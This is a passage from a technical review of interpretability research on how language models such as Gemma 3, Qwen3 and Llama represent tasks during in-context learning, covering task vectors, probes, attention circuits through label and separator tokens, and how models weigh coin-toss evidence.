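Li and colleagues at DeepMind studied pre-trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Of the 14 simple tasks they used, five were about single words or names: opposites, capitals, French translations, the company behind a product, and the number of letters in a word. The other nine used short lists, for example picking the last of five words or the one colour among animals. Most tasks had 512 question-answer pairs. The prompts contained 1 to 32 demonstrations, each with a line break before the "A".

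For each model and task, the researchers used 8-shot prompts and 50 of the queries to find the layer whose vector at the pre-answer colon worked best. They tried every third layer in the smaller Gemma models and every sixth in the largest. They then measured restored accuracy on the remaining queries, so choosing the best of several layers could not inflate the result much. Letting the best layer change with the number of demonstrations made little difference.

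In Gemma 3, restored accuracy at the pre-answer colon rose with the number of demonstrations on 12 of the 14 tasks (11 in the paper's first version). The two exceptions involve counting. On the other tasks, restored accuracy rose roughly in step with ordinary few-shot accuracy, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable. In Qwen3, vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy on four tasks: two counting tasks, translation into French, and picking the first of five words.

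Both hypotheses allow this growth across demonstrations. As demonstrations accumulate, the model's answers improve and the vector at the colon becomes more useful. This single vector can contain information from several demonstrations.

In Gemma 3, task vectors from different sets of demonstrations became more alike as the prompts got longer, which suggests that they depended less on the particular examples. They also tended to become shorter, although on some tasks they lengthened first. The Qwen3 vectors did not follow the same pattern, so a change in vector length is not a reliable sign of accumulating evidence. Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors became longer with more demonstrations. This does not necessarily conflict with the Gemma 3 result, because a task vector is a whole activation and a steering vector is the difference between two average activations, which can grow while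 both activations shrink.

#### The other format tokens

The researchers then repeated the experiment at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They copied each vector to the corresponding token of a prompt without demonstrations and again searched for the best layer at each token. For most tasks, restored accuracy was close to zero at all four tokens, regardless of how many demonstrations came before them.

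The colon works better than the "A" immediately before it. The model cannot have gained evidence about the task between the two, because the colon is the only new token and is the same in every task. The model must therefore do something at the colon that it had not done at the "A", or at least not in a form this test can detect.

There were some exceptions. In Gemma 3, other format tokens partly restored the tasks of naming a product's company, picking the colour among animals, and picking the first of five words, as well as some tasks with longer answers. In Qwen3, vectors from the "Q" sometimes worked. Li and colleagues think a shortcut explains many of these cases, because the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the query. Copying the first word is always right when the task is to pick the first of five, and it finds the colour a third of the time if the colour is equally likely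 to be in any of three places.

#### Task identity is readable everywhere

Task identity can still be decoded between answers, despite the near-zero results. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the task from the residual stream at each format token. After eight demonstrations, the probes were almost perfect at all of these tokens in the middle and late layers, but less accurate in early layers. Task identity became decodable only after the first complete demonstration, but it reached high accuracy well before the transferable representation did.

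To check that the probes were not just recognising vocabulary, Li and colleagues also trained probes on nine list tasks that use the same words, such as picking the first or last word, reversing a list, or moving its first word to the end. The probes' accuracy remained high.

This control does not rule out every shortcut, because the lists and answers differ in length. For example, only one of the nine tasks turns three words into two. The lengths divide the tasks into five groups, so a probe using only the lengths could identify the task 5 times out of 9 (56 percent). To do better, it would have to distinguish tasks with the same lengths, such as picking the first word and picking the last. High accuracy on all nine tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the activations reflect the operation, but it does not establish that they contain a rule the model could apply.

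This contrast between a persistent task identity and a sporadic transferable representation is the main evidence for the just-in-time hypothesis.

#### Repeating the test with function vectors

The DeepMind team also repeated the experiment with function vectors, selecting the heads separately for each task and each token. In Qwen3, the vectors again worked mainly at the pre-answer colon. Function vectors do not overwrite the token they modify, so the original result was probably not just a side effect of overwriting.

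In Gemma 3, function vectors did not restore the tasks even at the pre-answer colon, so the test gives no evidence about timing in those models. Li and colleagues suspect the vectors were too weak, because activations in Gemma 3 grow from layer to layer and the model normalises them unusually. Function vectors worked in Gemma 2, which suggests the problem is not common to all Gemma models.

### Why a failed patch at an earlier token is weak evidence

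A vector at the final colon can affect the answer directly, because the layers above it at the same position produce the output. A vector at the "Q" can affect the answer only if a later token attends to the "Q" in a layer above the patch, receives the relevant information, and uses it correctly. If any of these steps fails, restored accuracy will be zero even if the vector contains a complete description of the task.

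In a prompt without demonstrations, later tokens may not attend much to the "Q". In a few-shot prompt, the model may attend to certain tokens for task information because it has recognised the repeated question-and-answer pattern, which a single question lacks. The patch changes the activations at one token, but the tokens after it still begin with activations that reflect a prompt without examples.

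The choice of layer adds a further difficulty. *Where Does In-Context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* hid the context from some layers of several models during translation and code generation, and found that beyond a certain depth the models no longer needed to attend to it. If later tokens also stop attending to the "Q" at some depth, a patch above that depth cannot work. A patch at a much lower layer may come before the model has built a task representation at the "Q". Patching may therefore work at only a few layers, and a search that tries every third or sixth layer could miss them.

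#### Models do read earlier format tokens

The objection matters more because models use earlier format tokens when they answer. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested several models on text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. They let each model process a full prompt with four demonstrations, then hid some of its tokens from the final question. They always left the instruction and the label tokens visible.

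When the researchers hid the content words of the demonstrations from the 33-billion-parameter Llama model, its average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points from 81.6 percent. When they hid the format tokens instead, it fell by 32.7 points. The format tokens had evidently absorbed information from the content words, because deleting those words from the prompt before the model could read them lowered accuracy much more than hiding them did, to 70.4 percent.

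Gemma 3 4B, a size that the DeepMind team also studied, gave a more complicated result. It averaged 18 percent on three tasks when only content words and labels were visible, and 86 percent when only format tokens and labels were. But hiding just the format tokens left it at 81 percent, apparently because punctuation and common function words provided much the same information.

These results show that tokens the final question attends to hold useful information about the demonstrations. They do not conflict with the just-in-time hypothesis, because Bai and colleagues' format tokens include the words and colons just before each earlier answer, where the model may have built a usable representation that it read again later. Distinguishing the hypotheses would require hiding these pre-answer tokens and the other format tokens separately.

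#### An earlier token can control the answer

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a vector at an earlier position can work at all. The researchers trained the vector to increase the probability of correct answers, with the model's weights fixed, instead of extracting it from a few-shot run. They compared it with extracted vectors in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on seven tasks ranging from antonyms to logical inference.

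| Vector | Accuracy at the last token | Accuracy at the fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted task vector | 37.8% | 2.2% |
| Function vector | 37.3% | 2.7% |
| Trained vector | 83.5% | 78.4% |

The trained vector worked nearly as well at the fourth token as at the last. At least in this model, then, a suitable vector at an earlier token can influence the answer, which makes it harder to attribute every failure at an earlier token to a missing route between that token and the answer.

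The low scores of the extracted vectors still don't rule out a usable representation at earlier tokens. If Yang and colleagues counted the fourth position from the start of the few-shot prompt, they extracted the vector before the first complete demonstration, when it could not yet contain the task. Training may also find vectors that the model would never produce by itself. The trained result shows that later tokens can use information at that position, but not that they normally get the task from it.

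### What happens when vectors move between tokens

Li and colleagues answered the objection most directly in further experiments that separated a vector's source position from its insertion position. In one set, they took vectors from the other format tokens of 8-shot prompts and inserted them at the final colon of a prompt without demonstrations, which gave the vectors a direct route to the answer. They excluded queries whose answer was their first word, so copying that word could not produce a success.

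Vectors from the colon after "Q" now partly restored the task, although the results varied between tasks and models. The original test had therefore missed some usable information at that token. This colon comes before the query, so part of a transferable representation existed before the model processed the question. That does not fit a strict version of the just-in-time hypothesis, in which nothing usable exists between answers.

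It is difficult to judge from this experiment how much more the other tokens contain. Overwriting the final colon with a vector from "Q" also removes the information that an answer should come next. The model may then predict a colon, because a colon follows "Q" in every prompt. A vector from the first colon causes less disruption, since both tokens are colons followed by a word, and this similarity may partly explain its greater success.

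In the other set of experiments, the researchers took the vector from the pre-answer colon, which they knew to be effective, and inserted it at other tokens. In Qwen3, inserting it at several of these tokens helped restore the task, so later tokens can evidently read those positions when they contain the right vector. This makes the failure of the vectors that normally occur there stronger evidence that those vectors lack something the task needs. Li and colleagues report this success only for Qwen3, so the objection that later tokens may have no route to those positions is stronger for Gemma 3.

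#### Probes that transfer between tokens

The team also tested whether different tokens encode task identity in the same way. They trained probes on one middle layer of the largest Gemma model, using the four format tokens where patching had mostly failed, then tested them on the colons before the answers in new prompts. The probes had perfect accuracy on most of the 30 tasks, which included some with longer answers. On the list operations, accuracy was 75 percent, or 81 percent when the training data left out the colon after "Q". Chance accuracy was about 3 percent across all tasks and 6 percent among the list operations.

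So the model marks the task in much the same way at tokens where the activations are usable and at tokens where they mostly are not. At the pre-answer colon, it seems to add information to this persistent signal, or put it into a form that later layers can use, rather than replace it with something unrelated.

The researchers then compared the directions the probes use with the 20 directions in which the transferable vectors vary most. For the simpler tasks, 40 to 60 percent of the probes' directions lay within those 20, compared with 10 to 25 percent for most list operations. When the researchers kept only these 20 directions, the probes still identified the simpler tasks correctly 99 percent of the time, but their accuracy on the list operations fell to 35 percent. The information that identifies a task therefore overlaps with the information that transfers, and the overlap is greater for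 simpler tasks.

Probes cannot show that the identity signal at "Q" influences the answer, but these results make a sharp division between an inert label and a usable representation less plausible. These models are better described as carrying some information about the task throughout, with a little of it usable at the colon after "Q" and much more at the colon before the answer.

### How much depends on the method

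Restored accuracy also depends on how the researchers score the answers. The DeepMind team counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a vector for the capitals task made GPT-2, a small older model, name a capital city for each of the 120 test countries, but only one was correct, by chance. Exact matching would give this vector a score of almost zero, although it clearly led the model to give the right kind of answer.

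Partial effects of this kind could be present at some of the other format tokens with near-zero results. Checking whether wrong answers at least belong to the right category would help detect them, especially for tasks such as capitals or French translation. This would be less useful for antonyms, where queries and answers are the same kinds of words.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, provide another comparison. Their starting point is an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head:

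u = w · u′ + b

Here u is the head's output at some token of the final question, and u′ is what that output would be if the head could not attend to the demonstrations. The number w is the share of attention that stays on the question, and b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts, then applied the averages to new questions without demonstrations, at every layer and token instead of at one chosen place. On a translation task, the methods compared as follows.

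| Model | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Replay at every layer and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 44% | 0% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 49% | 37% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 30% | 40% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 53% | 64% | 72% |

No model scored above 2 percent without demonstrations or a patch, so a single task vector recovers a good part of the task. Replaying the effects everywhere recovers nearly all of it. The function vector scored zero in Qwen3-4B, but both other methods recovered usable information that the same demonstrations had left in that model. A null result from one method therefore does not show that the information is absent.

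Xiong and colleagues found that, for simple tasks, replaying only at the format tokens of the final question worked almost as well as replaying at every token. In Qwen3-4B, both restored 67 percent accuracy on translation. The result fits the DeepMind finding that simple tasks depend heavily on a few format tokens. But the replay covers all the format tokens at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from the pre-answer colon. It also covers many layers, so some of its advantage over a task vector may come from the extra layers rather than the extra tokens.

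### Instructions may behave differently

The experiments on successive tokens use demonstrations, from which the model has to work out the task. An instruction can name the task directly, so usable information may be available as soon as the model has read the words that name it. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), researchers made a vector from a few tokens of the instruction "Give me the capital city" and inserted it at a placeholder token in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations probably still reflect mainly the words themselves. The vector restored 85 percent accuracy, but the construction was fragile and reached only about 6 percent in the chat version of the same model.

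*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared function vectors from instructions and from demonstrations. The 20 attention heads selected as most important for each kind of prompt included seven shared heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, though part of the benefit may come from the larger combined intervention. Because the heads differ so much, the timing that Li and colleagues found for demonstrations may not apply to instructions.

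### A more selective test

A stronger test of the earlier tokens would change only what the answer position reads from them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes two ways to do this in a transformer that produces numbers digit by digit. One blocks attention from the output position to a single earlier token in chosen layers and leaves every other connection intact. The other replaces that token's keys and values, the vectors that determine how much attention it receives and what information it passes on. The replacements come from a run with a different answer, and only the output position reads them.

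In the antonym prompt, the second method would replace the keys and values that the final colon receives from the last "Q" with those from a prompt about capitals. If the model then started naming capitals, or became less likely to say "late", it must have been using task information at the "Q". The test uses an ordinary few-shot run, so the final colon is already in the state in which it would retrieve the task. A null result for a single token would be inconclusive, because the model could get the same information from other tokens. Replacing the keys and values at all the "Q" tokens together, and then at all the earlier pre-answer colons, would show which group the answer depends on more.

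## How information travels from the examples to the answer

The DeepMind team compared successive format tokens, so its results don't show what the model stores at label tokens, such as "false" and "closed" in the antonym prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that information about the demonstrations collects at label tokens and then passes to the final token. If so, much of the model's information about the task may be stored between the positions that the DeepMind team tested. To find out, researchers have to trace how information moves between tokens.

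In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma-2 2B and checked their main results in the 9B and 27B versions. They used five tasks that the 2B model performs well: naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense, capitalising a word, naming an athlete's sport, and copying a word. In their prompts, a tab separates each input from its output, and a line break separates one demonstration from the next. The final tab is the pre-answer token, and the earlier tabs and line breaks are the other separators.

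### Cutting a single connection

Bakalova and colleagues traced the route by replacing keys and values, the vectors through which later positions get information from earlier ones. For example, if a capitals prompt contains the pair "Georgia, Tbilisi", they can cut the connection from "Tbilisi" to the final tab. They first run the model on a corrupted prompt, which keeps the tabs and line breaks but replaces all the countries and capitals with random words. They then run the model on the real prompt, but whenever the final tab attends to "Tbilisi", in any layer or head, it receives the key and value from the corrupted run. All other positions still receive the real key and value for "Tbilisi".

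The final tab can therefore still detect that a demonstration has an output at that place, and loses only information that depends on the actual words.

Bakalova and colleagues cut every connection outside a proposed circuit in this way and measured how often the model still answered correctly. This tests whether the remaining connections are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

### Gathering from the label tokens

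In the simplest circuit tested, information flows only from each input to its own output, from every output to the final tab, and from the query to the final tab. Demonstrations cannot influence one another, so the model has to infer the task at the final tab by combining information from separate examples. The table shows the accuracy of the 2B model with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Full model | Gathering only | Gathering plus links between examples | All earlier separators cut |
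|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% | 91% |
| Capitals | 88% | 41% | 80% | 85% |

The gathering circuit alone keeps at least 85 percent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 percent on capitalisation and capitals. Differences of a few points mean little, because each figure comes from 100 test questions. On copying, for example, the gathering circuit did slightly better than a model missing only the separator connections, even though it lacks those and others.

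The gathering step also explains where function vectors come from. Bakalova and colleagues used Todd and colleagues' procedure to select the ten attention heads at the final token that contribute most to each task. Most of these heads carry information from label tokens to the final tab. Four heads, in layers 12 to 14, rank in the top ten and carry this information in all five tasks. A function vector therefore seems to consist largely of information that these heads have collected from the demonstrations. But the procedure scores heads only by their effect at the final token, so it can't show whether the same heads assemble something similar elsewhere.

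The researchers tested what the label tokens contribute by replacing these tokens' keys and values with those from other prompts. When the replacements came from different but correct country-capital pairs, accuracy did not fall, so the final tab evidently does not need information about which countries the prompt mentioned. When the pairs were mismatched, such as Canada with Beijing, performance broke down on four of the five tasks. The label tokens therefore hold information about the relation between input and output, which is possible only because each has already received information from its input.

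The exception was the sports task, where the model kept more than 90 percent of its accuracy when the examples paired athletes with the wrong sports. The model can apparently identify that task just from having athletes as inputs and sports as outputs. So models can tolerate wrong labels without having learned to ignore them.

The information at label tokens may not yet be in the form used at the final token. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues studied Gemma-1 2B with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features. They found features earlier in the prompt that detect when a task has been performed, and separate features that make the model perform it. The detecting features help activate the executing ones through both the attention and feedforward parts of the layers. A label token can therefore contribute to the task representation without containing a finished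 one. This fits the DeepMind finding that the pre-answer token adds to a task signal already present elsewhere.

### Refining each example in the light of earlier ones

The missing accuracy on capitals and capitalisation comes from connections between demonstrations. For capitals, Bakalova and colleagues raised accuracy from 41 to 80 percent by restoring the links from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. Capitalisation needed links from each output to all later outputs. With these links added, the chosen circuits recovered at least 90 percent of the full model's accuracy on all five tasks at ten demonstrations, in all three model sizes.

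The two kinds of connection operate mostly at different depths. Information moves from earlier examples to later ones in the lower half of the network, and from the examples to the final tab in the middle and upper layers. The division is not strict, since two of the four heads that gather information at the final tab in every task also carry information between outputs in some tasks.

Larger models still need these links, more for some tasks than for others. On capitals, the gathering circuit alone reached 78 percent in the 9B model and 80 percent in the 27B model, against about 90 percent for the full models. On capitalisation it reached only 16 and 34 percent, although both full models were always right. The researchers chose the circuits using the 2B results, so the good performance of the same circuits in the larger models is a fairly independent check.

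These links are the best candidate so far for gradual accrual, because a later label token holds information that depends on earlier demonstrations. But that information is often quite general. On the capitals task, mismatching the earlier pairs made no clear difference as long as the outputs were still capital cities. The links between outputs mainly conveyed that the outputs are capital cities, and the links between inputs conveyed that the inputs are countries. On the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, the links also carried some information about the rule itself. Accuracy was 89 percent with intact links, 81 percent when they carried only the type of output, and 56 percent when they carried nothing useful.

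The earlier examples also affect how the model represents the query word. With three demonstrations of the capitals task, the circuit answered 79 percent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 58 percent when the final tab before the answer received the query's activations from a prompt in which random words replaced the earlier countries. Replacing them with other countries did not lower accuracy. The model therefore prepares the query "Germany" for a task about countries before it reaches that tab, which a strict just-in-time account would not predict.

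These experiments show that later examples depend on earlier ones, but not that the representation grows with each example. Bakalova and colleagues did not test whether the tenth label token holds a better description of the task than the third.

One reason the model refines its examples may be that the final token has only a limited number of layers in which to combine them. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear function from examples, with some connections missing throughout training. Without connections between demonstrations, shallow models did much worse than normal ones. Connections between outputs closed most or all of the gap. These connections let the model do part of the work at many positions in parallel, before the final token needs the result.

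### When the examples are ambiguous

Bakalova and colleagues designed a harder version of the past-tense task, in which gathering information from separate examples should fail. Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and the past, so the pair "put, put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous in this way.

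The full model still answered 95 percent of questions correctly, but the gathering circuit's accuracy fell to 56 percent, from 93 percent on the ordinary task. Most of the circuit's errors were copies of the query. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised its accuracy only to 68 percent. To reach 90 percent, the researchers had to restore several more kinds of connection, some of them through separators.

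An exact Bayesian calculation would avoid this problem. "Put, put" fits copying and forming the past tense equally well, so such ambiguous pairs would favour neither task, and a single clear pair such as "give, gave" would rule out copying. The gathering circuit behaves more like a vote in which the ambiguous examples count for copying.

The full model could avoid this in two ways. The ambiguous examples might take on the past-tense interpretation after the model has read a clear example, or the clear examples might change so that they outweigh the ambiguous ones. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers replaced what the final tab reads from one group of label tokens with activations from a prompt whose examples were all of the same kind.

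| Label tokens replaced | Replacements from an all-ambiguous prompt | Replacements from an all-clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous ones | 90% | 94% |
| The three clear ones | 2% | 46% |

Without replacement, accuracy was 90 percent. The top row shows that the ambiguous label tokens do not need information from the clear examples. The 46 percent figure is the most informative, because it shows that three label tokens from a prompt of only clear pairs could not reliably outweigh seven ambiguous ones, even though such tokens should be good evidence for the past-tense task. The clear label tokens in the mixed prompt evidently differ from these because the model has already read ambiguous examples when it reaches them.

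This is stronger evidence than the capitals result for an effect of earlier examples, because the links now carry information that helps decide between two tasks. The contribution of "give, gave" depends on what came before it, which does not fit a simple picture in which each demonstration adds a fixed amount of evidence to a total. The test covers only one pair of tasks and one model size.

### Does one pre-answer token inform the next?

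Gradual accrual could also work by relay. The model might build a task vector at the first tab after a complete demonstration, pass it to the next tab, and improve it there. The last column of the accuracy table shows the results of testing this idea by preventing the earlier tabs and line breaks from receiving or passing on information about the actual words. Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points on four tasks and did not fall on the sports task. In the two larger models, no task lost more than 5 points.

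In ordinary prompts, the model does not depend on such a relay. It builds the representation at the final tab mostly from label tokens, much as the just-in-time hypothesis predicts. Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different method and different tasks in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They blocked all attention between pre-answer tokens in Llama 3 8B while it classified sentences, and average accuracy fell only 1.56 points from 68.55 percent.

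Ambiguous prompts may be an exception. When the demonstrations alone are hard to reconcile, a model might still pass information from one answer position to the next. Cutting the earlier separators in ambiguous prompts lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent, and the circuit that recovered almost all of the performance includes links from each tab to the next. Bakalova and colleagues added these links together with others, so the effect of these links alone is unknown.

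#### Why studies disagree about separators

Other experiments suggest that separators and template words matter a lot. Cho and colleagues describe a route in which the meaning of the input text is first gathered at the colon before each label, then passed to the label token. The final colon then receives information from the label tokens that best match the query. In Llama 3 70B, the representation of the text was indeed clearest at the colon, and it appeared at the label token a few layers later. Bai and colleagues' masking experiments also found that hiding format tokens did far more harm than hiding content words.

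The studies remove different things when they cut a connection.

| Study | Change to the model's run | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bakalova and colleagues | Earlier separators carry activations from a prompt with random words but the same template | At most 8 points at ten demonstrations |
| Cho and colleagues | Label tokens cannot attend to the colon before them | 3.4 points |
| Cho and colleagues | The colon cannot attend to the text of its demonstration | 30.6 points |
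| Bai and colleagues | The final question cannot attend to template tokens | 32.7 points in Llama 33B, averaged over several tasks |

A corrupted prompt still shows the model a series of inputs and outputs. Blocking or hiding a token removes this cue along with any information about the examples. Performance can therefore drop sharply after blocking because the model no longer recognises the format, even if the separator held no information about the task.

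Some of the results do look as if the model lost the answer format. Bai and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B sorted news articles into four categories with 0.9 percent accuracy when the final question could attend only to content words and labels. Guessing would give about 25 percent, and the same model reached 50.2 percent with no demonstrations. Missing task information cannot explain a score so far below both, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid category names.

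Cho and colleagues' largest loss has the same feature. Preventing the colons from reading their demonstrations lowered accuracy to about 38 percent, well below the 51 percent that the model achieved without demonstrations. If the colon were the main route from text to label, blocking the next step, from colon to label, should also have lowered accuracy substantially. It lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the label tokens must be able to get the information another way. Bakalova and colleagues found that a direct connection from input to label is largely sufficient, although they caution that the bare tab in their template may work differently from the word "label" and a colon in Cho and colleagues' template.

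Bai and colleagues also tested how much models rely on the template's words as markers by replacing words such as "Article" and "Answer" with meaningless strings. Llama 33B's average accuracy fell from 81.6 to 68.2 percent when the strings stayed the same across demonstrations, and to 64.2 percent when they changed from one demonstration to the next. The 7-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy fell much further with the constant strings, from 74.8 to 15.5 percent. The words' meaning and their repetition both help the model follow the prompt's structure.

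The difference in method does not explain everything, because the format tokens in Bai and colleagues' prompts had also absorbed content. The label tokens stayed visible, so the results do not show that separators matter more than labels. The inputs were often whole articles, and a model may have more use for intermediate collection points when it reads an article than when it reads a single country name. A direct comparison would keep the template tokens visible but take their keys and values from a prompt with the same template and unrelated articles. If accuracy did not drop, the tokens would mainly be serving as markers.

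### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Most of the tasks so far draw on knowledge already stored in the model. When the task is to name the capital of Germany, for example, the demonstrations only have to indicate that capitals are wanted. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) contrast such knowledge tasks with categorisation tasks, which need several demonstrations to establish the rule. In their main example, the model has to answer 0 for strings of up to five characters and 1 for longer ones. In LLaMA-7B, one demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70 percent, whereas accuracy on string length took more than seven demonstrations to pass 80 percent.

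A task vector from the pre-answer token worked well for capitals, but for string length it left the model near the 50 percent expected from guessing. Copying the activations at all the label tokens into a prompt whose demonstrations had random answers worked considerably better. In one version of the task, with strings built from only two different letters, the model scored 78 percent with real demonstrations, 66 percent with the copied label tokens, 61 percent with a task vector averaged over many prompts, and 57 percent with a task vector from a single prompt.

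The comparison somewhat favours the label tokens, because patching them changes several positions instead of one. Even so, the averaged task vector scored slightly higher, 62 percent against 60, when the task was to separate low digits from high ones. The results still differ clearly from those for capitals, where patching label tokens worked best at earlier layers than patching the final token. One would expect this shift if information moves from the labels into a single task vector, but Zheng and colleagues did not see it in the categorisation task.

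Low restored accuracy at the pre-answer token can mean that the rule remains spread across the demonstrations, even while the model is using it. Neither a steadily growing task vector nor one that appears just in time would describe this case well.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out in more detail how a model can apply a rule of this kind. In their prompts, each example sentence is followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In all three models they studied (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B), a label token works like an entry in a lookup table. Its key encodes the category of the sentence before it, and its value identifies the label. In Qwen, about twenty middle-layer heads write this category into the label token by attending directly to the words of the sentence. At the final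 arrow, upper-layer heads attend to the label tokens whose category matches the query and copy their labels.

In Qwen, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence from the other category lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 2.87. Changing only the keys at the label tokens, in nine upper layers, lowered them by 2.35, or about 80 percent of the full effect. Substituting a different sentence from the same category had almost no effect. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt had an effect that passed mostly through the values instead.

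Here each label token records one case, and the model looks up the relevant cases when it has a query, so it does not need a general description of the rule at any one token. This may be why a task vector transfers poorly in categorisation. A vector taken after a dummy query could contain the label the model retrieved for that query, which would not help with a different query.

The lookup differs from how Gemma-2 gathers information from the examples. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys of the label tokens, or the vectors matched against those keys at the final tab, with those from other correct examples of the same task. Accuracy never changed by more than 4 points, so attention from the final tab was not stronger for examples that resembled the query. This makes sense for capitals because every example illustrates the same relation, whereas with arbitrary categories only examples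 from the query's own category show which label to give.

Even in this lookup, label tokens hold some information about earlier demonstrations. Gao and Gao found heads in layers 1 to 9 of Qwen that detect, at each label token, whether the same label has appeared before. Other heads combine these signals at the final arrow and help switch the lookup on. Qwen retrieved the right label about 20 percent of the time with one demonstration per category, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Part of this improvement therefore comes from Qwen becoming more likely to use the examples, rather than from a better representation of the rule. Disabling the repetition detectors clearly reduced retrieval only in Qwen, so the evidence for this part of the account is weaker for the other two models.

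The heads that perform the lookup also favour recent labels, and in Qwen about two dozen other heads counteract this by lowering the probability of the last label. When Gao and Gao disabled these counteracting heads, the model followed the most recent label. Even with them intact, reordering the demonstrations changed the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. So the order of the examples can affect the answer through a single retrieval at the end, without any running tally.

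## Whether models keep a running tally or re-read the evidence

A running tally would record both what the evidence suggests and how much of it the model has read. The amount may not affect the current answer, but it determines how far the answer should move when new evidence arrives. Weihan Li and colleagues used this fact to look for such a tally in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026).

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

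Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability, and every value is equally plausible at the start. After k heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

One head in two tosses gives a predicted probability of heads of 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. If three more heads follow, the prediction based on two tosses rises to 0.71 (5/7), while the prediction based on forty rises only to 0.53 (24/45).

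Li and colleagues call a model's current prediction the content of a belief. The belief's evidence weight is the number of new observations the prediction counts for when the model revises it. For an ideal Bayesian observer, the evidence weight after n tosses is n.

To measure the weight, the researchers gave a model old evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They varied both proportions and fitted the model's answers to the equation

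p = c + a·π + S·κ.

Here a is how strongly the final answer still depends on the old evidence, S is how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. The weight is then

w = m·a/S.

The ratio a/S is the influence of all the old evidence divided by that of all m new tosses, and multiplying it by m converts it into a number of tosses, w. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. If a model's answers are all too close to 0.5, a and S shrink by the same factor and w stays the same.

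The study tested nine open-weight chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a record, which listed the tosses one by one, and others contained a summary, which gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers then asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal observer would make the same prediction from the record as from the summary, whichever question was asked.

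### The same tosses with different weights

Depending on the model and question, models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the tosses were presented as a record, and of 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The table gives the weights for five of the models. The correct value in every cell is 64.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
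|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did not come closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

The difference between records and summaries also appears in a simpler comparison that doesn't require fitting an equation. The researchers paired prompts containing a record with prompts containing a summary, choosing pairs for which a model gave almost the same probability for the next toss, and then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In Qwen3-8B, adding mostly heads instead of mostly tails changed the answer by 0.26 after a summary but only 0.12 after a record. The answers of three other models also changed more after a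 summary. Qwen3.8-27B's answer changed more after a record (0.11 against 0.04), and Qwen3-32B's changed by about the same amount after either.

These results do not fit a model that builds up a single count while reading and uses it for every question. The question came after the evidence, so it could not change any activations at the tosses or the summary. Yet Qwen3-8B gave the same summary as much weight as 56 tosses under one question and 13 under the other. Llama-3.1-8B gave a stated probability of heads as much weight as 54 tosses when asked about the next toss, but did not revise it at all when asked about the next 100.

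Still, a model might have a count and fail to use it. When Qwen3-235B was asked for the expected number of heads after a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74 percent of its answers repeated the old proportion. Its weight of 100 therefore averages answers that ignored the new tosses with answers that used them.

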